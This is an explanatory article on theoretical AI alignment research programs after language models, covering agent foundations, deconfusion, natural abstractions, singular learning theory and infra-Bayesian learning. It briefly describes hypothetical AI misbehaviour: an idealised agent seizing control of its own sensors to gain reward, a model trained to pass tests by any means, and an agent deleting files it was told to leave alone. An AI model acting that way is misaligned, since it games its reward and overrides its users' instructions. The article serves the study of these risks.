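# Theoretical AI alignment programs that continued after language models

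## Theoretical alignment research before and after language models

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to. Definitions of this goal differ. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, while *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets the narrower aim of building agents that behave as their user intends. An agent that helped its user with a harmful plan would be aligned in the 2018 sense but not in the 2014 sense.

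Theoretical alignment research looks for definitions, theorems and concepts about safe AI rather than results from training and testing models. Between about 2015 and 2020, much of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from people around it. Much of this work aimed at deconfusion, which means making a topic clear enough to reason about without contradiction or nonsense. Then neural networks trained on text became the most capable AI systems, and theorists had to decide what their results applied to. MIRI (2024) says it began cutting back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Other programs continued, and some of them changed their plans.

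### An agent with its beliefs and goals written down

The theorists usually studied an idealised agent. Such an agent has a set of hypotheses about the world, a probability for each hypothesis, and a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number for how good it is.

A small example shows how the parts fit. A delivery robot has to cross a river, and the bridge is either open or closed. The robot can't see the bridge from the depot. It starts with a probability of 0.7 that the bridge is open; this starting probability is its prior. Then it notices that the road from the bridge is empty. Suppose the road is empty 20% of the time when the bridge is open and 90% of the time when it is closed. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

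P(open | empty road) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.34

The result is the posterior, the robot's belief after seeing the evidence. To choose an action, the robot also needs utilities. Suppose the bridge route has a utility of 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and a detour has a utility of 6 either way. The expected utility of an action is its average utility, with each case weighted by its probability. Before the robot looked at the road, the bridge route had an expected utility of 7, higher than the detour's 6. Afterwards, the bridge route's expected utility is 3.4, so the robot takes the detour.

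The state of the bridge is also a latent variable, a quantity in the robot's model that the robot never observes directly but that accounts for what it does observe.

Such an agent appeals to people worried about safety because everything worth inspecting is visible. They can read its goal, check its list of hypotheses and prove what it will do. Nobody had a design for a smarter-than-human system, so Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. They wanted to understand precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and why a given practical system would solve it. They wrote that the second kind of understanding had to wait until practical smarter-than-human systems existed.

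The most general version of the idealised agent replaces the two hypotheses with all the environments that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed this model of prediction in 1964. Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards in 2000 and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein started from this work and described its flaws. AIXI stands outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it is trying to model. AIXI's reward also depends on its observations, so a very capable agent of this type would benefit from seizing control of its own sensors.

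Soares and Fallenstein also raised a problem they called ontology identification. Suppose an agent's goal is to have as much diamond in the world as possible, and someone has defined diamond exactly, as an arrangement of atoms. The agent's model of the world is a computer program that happens to predict well. To apply the definition, the agent has to identify which parts of that program represent atoms, and Soares and Fallenstein had no solution for this.

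Theorists of the period were already dissatisfied with the idealised agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) organised their survey, *Embedded Agency*, around the false separation between agent and world. MIRI also announced a second agenda, on learning systems, in *New paper* (2016) and planned to give it about half of its research time. But the objections in *Embedded Agency* concern how to formalise good reasoning for an agent that is part of its world, and they leave open what to do with a capable system that comes with no formal reasoning procedure.

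### A network trained on text

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The model computes these probabilities through many multiplications and additions, using numbers called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters. These are random at the start of training, so the model's first predictions are random too.

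Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, which is the loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Averaged over a text of n tokens, with θ standing for all the parameters together, this gives

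L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Gradient descent is the method that brings this number down. For each parameter, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes and η sets the size of the step. Each step uses a small batch of text, and training repeats the step a very large number of times. Nobody enters a fact about Paris or a rule about nouns. If the model ends up with something that works like such a fact or rule, that is because it helped to lower the loss.

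Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers or attempts tasks, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. The scorer may be another network that developers trained on people's preferences between answers, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the parameters in further small steps to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The trained model is still a long list of numbers, and it runs without the scorer.

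### What the idealised agent has and the network lacks

The network has no explicit utility function. The loss and the reward are explicit, but they belong to the training process, and the network they shaped does not necessarily contain a copy of them. A model that earned reward for passing tests may have come to aim at writing correct code or at passing tests by any means, or it may have nothing that should be called an aim. Applying a theorem that begins "let U be the agent's utility function" therefore requires first identifying U. One can always construct a utility function afterwards that gives the highest score to whatever the system did, but that function doesn't predict what the system will do next.

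It has no explicit hypothesis class either, meaning no stated set of ways the world might be. With the delivery robot, a critic can look at the list of hypotheses and object that it omits a bridge open only to pedestrians. Such an omission matters because many guarantees in learning theory assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Technically, a network's hypothesis class is every function that some setting of its parameters would produce, and singular learning theory starts from this set. But these functions are ways of predicting tokens, and nobody can go through them to check whether the real world is included. Ordinary gradient descent also adjusts a single setting of the parameters rather than keeping a posterior over the functions. If a language model compares different accounts of its situation while it works, it does so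 in an internal form that nobody specified.

The broadest difference is that nobody designed the internals of a trained network. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the loss, and training produces the rest. Even if a network contains something like a goal or a model of the world, researchers have to find it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, now face a concrete form of the diamond problem. The 2014 version asked how to find what represents diamonds in an imaginary program, whereas they work with a real one that consists of billions of numbers and can talk fluently about diamonds.

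Supporters of theoretical research have given a fairly bleak account of how much this damages it. Resolution, a nonprofit that employs many of the field's researchers, states in its launch announcement that asymptotic safety guarantees (proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough training and data) exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It adds that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. The founders were arguing for a large new organisation, so they had a reason to stress the limits of small ones. But several of them came from one of those small groups, so they were also criticising their own work.

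Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, presents the older MIRI-style research as a way to ask sharper questions about how a superintelligence would behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. The theory was never meant to describe chatbots, and a system at the end of that process might look more like the idealised agent than today's models do. This defence assumes that training leads to such a system, and a skeptic can fairly ask for evidence that it does. Gillen also concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

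### Three responses

One response is to keep the theory and argue that people will need it later, and Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the clearest example. *Agent Foundations*, a page from the alignment mentoring program MATS, describes the agenda as trying to build a foundational mathematical theory of agents that are approximately rational and have limited computing power. The limit on computing power removes one unrealistic feature of AIXI, which no computer could run. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the theory is eventually meant to be used to analyse threats from unaligned agents rigorously and to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. Petillo, in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, gives the motive as the need for more theory if AI is to be safe and reliable at scale. Whatever Kosoy proves will hold for systems that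 satisfy the assumptions, so someone will then have to build such a system or show that a network is close enough to one.

Other researchers look for the theory's objects inside trained networks. John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, the idea that some concepts suit the world so well that very different minds would arrive at them. The mathematics began with idealised agents. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two Bayesian agents that make the same predictions with different latent variables, and ask when one agent's variables translate into the other's. Wentworth's yearly statement of plans, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), includes what he calls the "mind-first prong". The idea is to train a network on data from real physical systems, work out what it represents and in what format, repeat this with other architectures and data, and see where the results converge.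 A concept that turned up every time would be a good candidate for a natural one. So far this is more a plan than a body of results. Wentworth writes that most of the effort in recent years went into studying physical systems directly, and that he and Lorell understand the network side less well.

The remaining response is to turn a theoretical quantity into a measurement. Timaeus, a research group announced in October 2023, took up singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The group tries to estimate the local learning coefficient, a local version of a quantity in the theory, in real networks. The coefficient measures how quickly the region of nearby parameter settings that perform almost as well as the trained network shrinks as the allowed drop in performance gets smaller. A lower value means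 a simpler solution in the theory's sense. Estimating the coefficient requires no utility function and no knowledge of what the parts of the network do.

In its first progress report, Timaeus named as a main uncertainty whether anyone could compute this number, which is related to the volume of a region of parameters, for a network of realistic size. A year later, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters and no longer had serious worries about tractability, though this is the group's assessment of its own tools. Applying the measurement to alignment also requires a further argument connecting it to whether a model is safe.

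These responses overlap in practice. Wentworth's plan lists singular learning theory, "or something like it", as probably necessary for the search inside networks, though he adds that it does not answer the core question of how networks come to represent structure in the world.

### The programs and the people

Two other programs fit the scheme less well. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of causes and effects with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and utilities, and researchers use them to work out what the agent has a motive to observe or influence. The diagrams still assume an idealised agent with an explicit goal, so it is hard to know what to put in the utility node for a language model. Refine was a fellowship that had no theory of its own and supported people who wanted to develop new ones.

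These programs are all small except Resolution. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, puts the whole natural abstractions effort at between one and ten full-time researchers. Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), was at one point trying to hire its third researcher. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported Resolution's launch in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Within a couple of months, it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching thirty staff, according to a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

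Resolution has also drawn people from outside singular learning theory. Sam Eisenstat belongs to Resolution's agent foundations team, and one of the team's first projects builds on his theory of concepts, which Shallow Review counts as part of natural abstractions research. Wentworth was an independent researcher when Filan (2022) interviewed him in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Kosoy holds posts at CORAL, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and the Technion, a university in Israel, and describes the research at all three as the same.

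| Program | Main people | Started | Home, with year of latest information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learning theory | Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel | 2020, within an agenda from 2018 | CORAL, ALTER and the Technion (Kosoy, 2026) |
| Natural abstractions | John Wentworth, David Lorell, Sam Eisenstat | About 2020 | Independent (Wentworth, 2022); Resolution (Eisenstat, 2026) |
| Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability | Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden | 2023, as Timaeus | Resolution (2026) |
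| Causal influence diagrams for agent incentives | Tom Everitt and co-authors | 2019 | Google DeepMind and universities (2025) |
| Refine, a fellowship for conceptual researchers | Adam Shimi | 2022 | Conjecture, an AI safety company in London (2022) |

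## Deconfusion: the argument for clarifying concepts first

Some theoretical alignment researchers plan no experiments, usually arguing that the subject needs clearer concepts before experiments can help. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* made "deconfusion" the common name for this work of clarifying concepts. In the update, published under the name of Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, board member Anna Salamon remarked that without the concept of deconfusion, the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

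Soares illustrated the idea with infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were nearly as confused. Georg Cantor later resolved the confusion by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off. Pairing each whole number n with n + 8 shows that the list starting at 9 is as long as the list starting at 1, although it lacks eight members. Subtraction fails because removing one infinite collection from another may leave eight things, none, or infinitely many. A student can now learn this in an afternoon without being as clever as Cantor, and Soares hoped that alignment would eventually have concepts that spread as easily.

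He didn't set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Some of the most important questions about advanced AI are ill-posed, because people can't state them without leaning on words they can't define.
2. Experiments on an ill-posed question mislead, because nobody knows what the result is a result about.
3. In past sciences, clear concepts came before dependable engineering.
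4. So conceptual work on AI is worth doing now, even where nobody can test it yet.

Even if the first three are true, the fourth doesn't quite follow. It also requires that researchers can tell, without a test, whether a concept has really become clearer. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated assumption.

### Which questions are ill-posed

Soares gave an example of his own confusion. Nobody worries that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will take over the world, because it reasons only about a Go board. So some alignment problems seem to start when a system reasons about the real world, but he was unsure what that means. It can't require considering the exact physical universe as a possibility, since ancient humans reasoned about the world without knowing physics. Perhaps the system has to build an internal representation of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's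 beliefs about a forest full of spirits would count as one when a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspected that even these questions were confused.

The first premise is hard to reject after reading this, and language models haven't settled the matter. They can produce long descriptions of the world, but to know whether a model represents reality in the way that matters for danger, we still have to specify what that way is.

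Many other questions are well-posed, though, such as whether a coding agent deletes files that its user asked it to leave alone. The argument therefore holds only if safety depends on the ill-posed ones. MIRI thought it did, because it considered the words "optimization" and "aiming" too vague for anyone who has to point a very powerful optimizer at a target. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but humans ended up wanting things that were only correlated with fitness, and they invented birth control. Training might go wrong in the same way, and Soares could not say precisely what would prevent it. Developers who expect to catch such failures by testing and correcting behaviour will find this much less worrying.

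### Experiments before definitions

Soares made a milder claim about experiments than the second premise. MIRI chose not to work on making current systems more robust because it thought that systems built on similar principles would stay too opaque to align, even after major progress. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agents, went further. He argued that he can't usefully experiment on existing models because they don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. Powerful agents would display it, but they don't exist and would be too dangerous to build for this purpose. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agency but don't yet understand it.

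The worry about misleading results has some merit. Suppose two teams test whether a chatbot has goals. One checks whether its choices stay the same when a question is reworded, and the other looks for signs of planning inside the network. If their results disagree, more data won't settle the matter, because the teams have measured different things and called them both "goals".

But experiments on badly defined quantities have often helped to define them. People built thermometers for about two centuries before Lord Kelvin defined temperature in a way that didn't depend on any particular substance. They noticed that mercury and alcohol thermometers, set to agree at two fixed points, gave different readings in between. The measurements were misleading, but people learned from the discrepancy that their concept of temperature needed work. So the second premise is too strong. An experiment can't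 settle an ill-posed question by itself, and people easily read too much into one, but this is a reason to do conceptual work alongside experiments rather than before them.

### Whether concepts came first in other sciences

MIRI's main historical example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many phenomena through an intuition he could convey only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell then described these phenomena mathematically, in what Soares says were "three lines". (Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside later condensed.) But Faraday built a simple electric motor in 1821 and a generator in 1831, and commercial telegraphs were running well before Maxwell's theory. Another of MIRI's examples, Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of calculus, came well over a century after people started using it. In both cases, engineers and scientists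 made a lot of progress with confused concepts, and clearer ones then helped them go faster and teach what they knew.

Soares claimed that people need clear concepts to build AI safely, not to build it at all. He pointed out that evolution produced intelligence with no model of what it was doing. The historical record is less helpful for his claim about safety, because Faraday could safely be wrong many times. Altair cites nuclear physicists, who got their first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But before the first self-sustaining reactor in 1942, they had built and measured a long series of smaller piles that could not keep a reaction going. This seems to support doing careful experiments on weaker systems.

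Alan Turing is a better case for the theorists. His 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of formal logic is provable. At the time, a computer was normally a person who did calculations, and nobody had built a general-purpose machine. Altair says Turing almost certainly ran no experiments for the paper, but he also says, wrongly, that Turing already had considerable experience with computers and developed the theory of computation so that people could build better ones. A commenter who remembered Turing's aim from Andrew Hodges's biography corrected the post, and someone, apparently Altair, replied that he hadn't been very confident and was happy to have the error flagged.

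The part about experiments holds up, however. To show that no such procedure existed, Turing had to define a mechanical procedure exactly. He did so by imagining a clerk with pencil and paper who reads and writes one symbol at a time and can be in only finitely many states of mind. His definition came years before computers were built, and in 1945 he was designing one himself.

Turing also had two advantages that theorists of agency lack. Hilbert's question gave him a way to test a proposed definition, since it either led to an answer or it didn't. And Alonzo Church had reached the same answer that year from a very different definition, which Turing proved equivalent to his own. When two people separately formalise a vague idea and arrive at equivalent definitions, that is good evidence that they have captured something real. A critic of Altair's post added that computation may formalise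 unusually neatly. Until theorists of agency have a comparable result, the Turing analogy shows only that this kind of success is possible.

### Telling clarity from its appearance

The fullest version of the feedback objection came from people who like theory, in a 2024 discussion about the direction of PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. They were commenting on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a grant. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and led it until that June, wrote that theory alone is a poor guide to what to do next, "or whether it's making progress at all". She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects fail because nothing forced the researchers to turn their abstract ideas into something measurable or useful.

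Lucas Teixeira, one of the organisation's new leaders, wanted quick feedback from current deep learning systems. He contrasted this with the older approach in agent foundations, which moves from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He called today's models proxies for the systems people fear and warned against forgetting that they are proxies.

Adam Scholl asked him what history he had in mind. Scholl's impression was that most work that founded a field involved empirical feedback, but often of a kind that scientists and engineers of the time would not have recognised. He found it hard to imagine Charles Darwin, Sadi Carnot or Claude Shannon saying they depended on "immediate feedback loops with present day" systems, and wondered whether PIBBSS would have admitted them.

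Teixeira thought it would. He said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial advances of their day. He rejected the view that, because nobody has a superintelligence to study, a long stretch of philosophy must come before any empirical work. He also recommended three books on the history and philosophy of science, including Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, on the early thermometers, and Friedrich Steinle's *Exploratory Experiments*, which is largely about Faraday, whom both MIRI and its critics cite in support of their views.

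Scholl's and Teixeira's positions are closer than they sound. Carnot had working steam engines to think about, Shannon worked at a telephone company's laboratory, and Darwin spent years on barnacles and corresponded with pigeon breeders. None of them got results overnight, as a machine learning researcher can, but they could all study the thing they were theorizing about, or something very like it. It is harder to say whether a language model is like a superintelligence in the way that a steam engine is like Carnot's ideal engine. If it is, a theorist who ignores language models is ignoring the best evidence available. If future agents differ in the respects that matter, as Gillen expects they will after modifying themselves, quick feedback could lead researchers towards the wrong problems.

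A long comment under Altair's post was much harsher. The critic wrote that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and never hear about the far larger amount that didn't. The critic also argued that theorists can already study two kinds of partial agent, humans and current AI models, and asked why anyone would trust a theory of agency on the first powerful AI if it explains nothing about either. Another commenter replied that most experiments fail too, and that counting failures ignores how valuable the successes were, such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic answered that experiments exist to weed out failed ideas, and that a theorist without them has no way to do so. The critic's argument seems stronger.

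Altair then narrowed his claim, saying he hadn't meant to rule out all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, he said, and will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he had no such theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is a reasonable account of slow research, but it gives outsiders nothing to check in the meantime.

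One commenter in the thread did report a test. The commenter had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting sequences drawn from the distribution that Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses, and apparently they were. The commenter called the connection very loose, but the prediction did come from idealised theory and could have failed on a real network.

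### Checks that need no experiment

Theorists have some ways of catching false clarity by themselves. Adam Shimi, who later ran the Refine fellowship, wrote two posts about deconfusion in the summer of 2021. He treated deconfusion as a search for a version of a concept that helps with some purpose, even if only curiosity. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) admitted that he would rush to a formula and then study it instead of the idea, because equations felt more like real research than talking did. He blamed this weakness on his training in theoretical computer science.

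This had happened to Shimi with goal-directedness, which is roughly the extent to which a system's behaviour comes from pursuing a goal. He published a mathematical treatment, and John Wentworth pointed out that it had this flaw. Shimi had also argued in a post that he didn't need to look at applications to clarify the concept, but he later decided he had been wrong.

As a remedy, he suggests pretending that the definition is already known to be wrong and looking for where it fails. He also suggests listing things that do and don't fall under the concept, building several toy models that contradict each other, and sometimes writing no mathematics for a while. One commenter on the post recommended having at least three different uses for a definition before trusting it, and compared this to triangulating a point on a map.

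These checks take little effort and would catch a definition that clashes with what its author already believes. They won't help when the author's beliefs about AI systems are wrong, which is the case Ammann and Teixeira worry about.

### Logical induction as a test case

Together, these views suggest that a successful deconfusion should let people say something coherent that they couldn't say before. The definition should work in uses its authors didn't have in mind, and other people should be able to adopt it. Eventually, it should change somebody's prediction or design.

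MIRI's favourite success is logical induction, which its researchers published in 2016 and which addressed a confusion about assigning probabilities to mathematical facts. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic ought to be certain of every digit of π. Yet it seems sensible to give a digit nobody has computed about a one in ten chance of being a 7.

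A logical inductor treats its probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market. Each day it sets prices between 0 and 1, and a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market deals in digits of π so far along that nobody can compute them in time to bet, and that it keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.30. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share a day makes on average

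0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

per share. By keeping the bets small enough, the trader can survive bad luck on a limited budget and still profit without limit. The condition forbids this, so the price has to approach 0.10, provided that no quick method picks out the 7s.

This does well on the early parts of the test. Soares wrote that a few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle. The definition is public, and anyone who knows the mathematics can work with it. It also has consequences well beyond digits of π. For example, the prices obey the ordinary laws of probability in the long run.

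Logical induction led to few predictions or designs. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers don't use it and aren't supposed to, and claimed only that it gives a hint about how real AI systems might reason. It clarified a question about probability, but the argument for deconfusion depends on whether it also clarified anything about AI safety, which is less certain.

Outsiders can't apply the test to much of what followed, because MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private. It had begun building software to test its intuitions and was looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent. Soares listed the drawbacks of secrecy, including less feedback from other scientists and less work for donors to judge. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to end soon. About two years later, MIRI began to cut back its alignment research. Fast advances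 elsewhere in AI could explain part of the cutback, but it is still evidence against relying on researchers' own sense that they are making progress.

### After models learned to prove theorems

By 2026 there was a new reason to doubt that people should spend years on this. If theoretical alignment research is largely mathematics, perhaps AI models can do it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February challenge that gave entrants a week to get their AI models to solve ten research-level questions. In August, Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that language models were refuting long-standing conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars.

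Some mathematicians would reply that the proofs were never the main difficulty. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that was easy to state and easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework that made it easy to express. Collas calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, and human understanding its real product. Both have an interest in defending their profession, and neither was writing about alignment, but their point applies there too. For example, nobody could have asked a model to prove Turing's result before someone had defined a mechanical procedure.

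Good definitions should therefore become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, and definitions also become easier to test. Someone with a new account of goal-directedness could ask a model to derive a hundred consequences, then check whether any are absurd. This would give quick feedback on the definition, but it wouldn't show whether real AI systems fit it.

Using AI for agent foundations research was less exciting in practice, at least in the spring of 2026. In a March thread, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher answered that coding models were good at producing simple empirical tests but had mediocre taste, and were otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". This is one person's impression, and it predates the results that Collas describes.

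It is also not obvious that mathematicians with less to prove would fill the gap. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted that pointing able people at alignment produces the work it needs, which requires living with unresolved questions for years and being willing to overhaul key ideas. In the commenter's experience, most attempts to recruit people into this work have failed.

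A commenter on *Why I funded PIBBSS* named James expected that even if agent foundations went well, developers would press on with much easier methods that assume AI will improve gradually. He was most persuaded by the argument that people may need the field to oversee alignment research done by AI. A model might produce a flawless proof that a system is "aligned" under some definition, but somebody would still have to judge whether the definition was any good.

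That use of deconfusion works only if the concepts are ready when the models are. Soares made a similar point for MIRI in 2018, writing that if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. On that view, a theorist who expects powerful AI soon has much the same reason as Teixeira to work with existing networks.

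## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Infra-Bayesianism is the central theory of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. A Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. Kosoy wants to eventually base an alignment method on the theory, but the results so far are about learning.

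### Why Bayesian guarantees need realizability

Bayesian learning comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the agent gave it a prior probability of w. The agent predicts by averaging over all its hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Measure loss as for a language model, by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The agent's total loss then exceeds that of someone who knew the truth by at most

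ln(1/w)

For w = 0.001 this is about 6.9, however long the agent goes on predicting.

The guarantee depends on realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. If it is not, w is zero and the bound is infinite. The agent still keeps updating, and it can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

Suppose the delivery robot considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge is open on 90% of days or on 30% of days. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, and the detour is now worth 8. In fact the bridge is open on 66% of days. After 200 days, 132 of them with the bridge open, the evidence favours the 90% hypothesis by

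(0.9/0.3)¹³² × (0.1/0.7)⁶⁸ ≈ 330,000 to 1

The robot now expects 9 from the bridge and takes it every day. It gets 6.6 a day on average, 1.4 less than it would get from the detour. Further evidence of the same kind only makes it more confident.

A longer list of frequencies would fix this error, but the bridge-keeper may also respond to the weather, the traffic or the robot's own habits. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that no list an agent could use will contain an exact description of the physical world, because the world is far more computationally complex than the agent.

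Learning is harder when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates this with the "grain of truth" problem. Alice and Bob play a game many times, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If both players' strategies lie outside H, both assumptions are false. Finding a general and natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it remains an open problem.

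The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that in reinforcement learning this usually takes an impractical amount of data. Infra-Bayesianism keeps an assumption about the environment but makes it much weaker.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

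An infra-Bayesian agent can represent a belief by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its own limit points. The maximin rule tells the agent to find the lowest expected utility of each policy over the set, and to choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

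choose π to maximise min over P in K of E_P[U(π)]

Here K is the credal set, π is a policy and U(π) is its utility. Adding mixtures and limit points to a set of distributions doesn't change the minimum, so requiring the set to be closed and convex loses no generality.

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), motivates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn as highly as one on black, but value both less than a bet on either colour from the first. No single probability of red explains this, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. Under the rule, someone whose credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 would value each bet on the second urn at $40.

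This is easier to compare with Bayesian choice in a bandit problem, where an agent picks an arm each round and receives a reward. Suppose arm A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and otherwise pays nothing, while arm B always pays 0.5.

The lowest expected reward is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the maximin agent takes B. Randomising doesn't help, since playing A with probability q guarantees only 0.5 − 0.2q. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the interval expects a reward of (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6 from A and takes A.

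If A's probability instead moves unpredictably within the interval from round to round, B still guarantees 0.5 a round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. The Bayesian's 0.6 depended on its prior and is not guaranteed. The Bayesian also needs a new prior over how the probability moves. If it assumes a fresh uniform draw each round, past payoffs carry no information about the next one, so it always plays A. If the probability is in fact 0.3 throughout, it still plays A every round and earns about 300.

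A Bayesian that wrongly assumes a fixed probability does better. Suppose A pays with probability 0.9 for 100 rounds and 0.3 after that. The agent stays with A for roughly another 200 rounds, until A's average payoff has fallen to 0.5. By then it has earned about 150 in 300 rounds, the same as B would have paid. So a false assumption doesn't always hurt, but the example of the robot at the bridge shows that it can cause losses every day indefinitely.

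### Regret against the maximin benchmark

The agent with two arms already knew A's interval, but usually it would have to learn such limits from experience. In Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) to every arm x. The agent has a class of hypotheses and doesn't know which one is true. A hypothesis is true if the distribution of outcomes always lies in the set it assigns to the chosen arm. Within that set, the distribution can change in any way and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

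The best reward per round that an agent could guarantee, if it knew h, is

V(h) = max over x of min over P in h(x) of E_P[r]

where r is the reward. If h* is the true hypothesis, regret over N rounds is

Regret(N) = N · V(h*) − E[total reward]

with the total reward taken in the worst case that h* permits. In the example with two arms, V is 0.5, so an agent that always plays A can have a regret of up to 0.2N. The goal is regret that grows more slowly than N. If it grows like √N, playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average loss per round to a tenth.

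This benchmark is weaker than the one more often used in work on adversarial environments, which compares the learner with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend the weaker benchmark by pointing out that in some reinforcement learning problems with a changing environment, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Bounds for bandits with many arms

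Kosoy's thesis allows infinitely many arms. In one example, a small city sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and the expected total number of these trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two destinations is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the expected total and the expected traffic on a third road, but not the split.

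The main theorem relies on four assumptions:

- Each credal set depends only on the expected value of the outcome.
- The permitted expected values form a flat slice through the set of possible outcomes, as when a plane cuts a ball.
- The reward is convex in the outcome and can't change faster than the outcome does.
- The hypotheses form a finite-dimensional family, and their conditions on outcomes depend linearly on the family's parameters.

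When the reward is the only feedback, the flatness assumption excludes hypotheses that only place a number within an interval, like the one for arm A, because a flat slice through a line segment is either one point or the whole segment. Kosoy reports that simple problems with such inequality constraints often have poor regret bounds. The difficulty goes away with finitely many arms, because older algorithms for adversarial bandits already handle that case.

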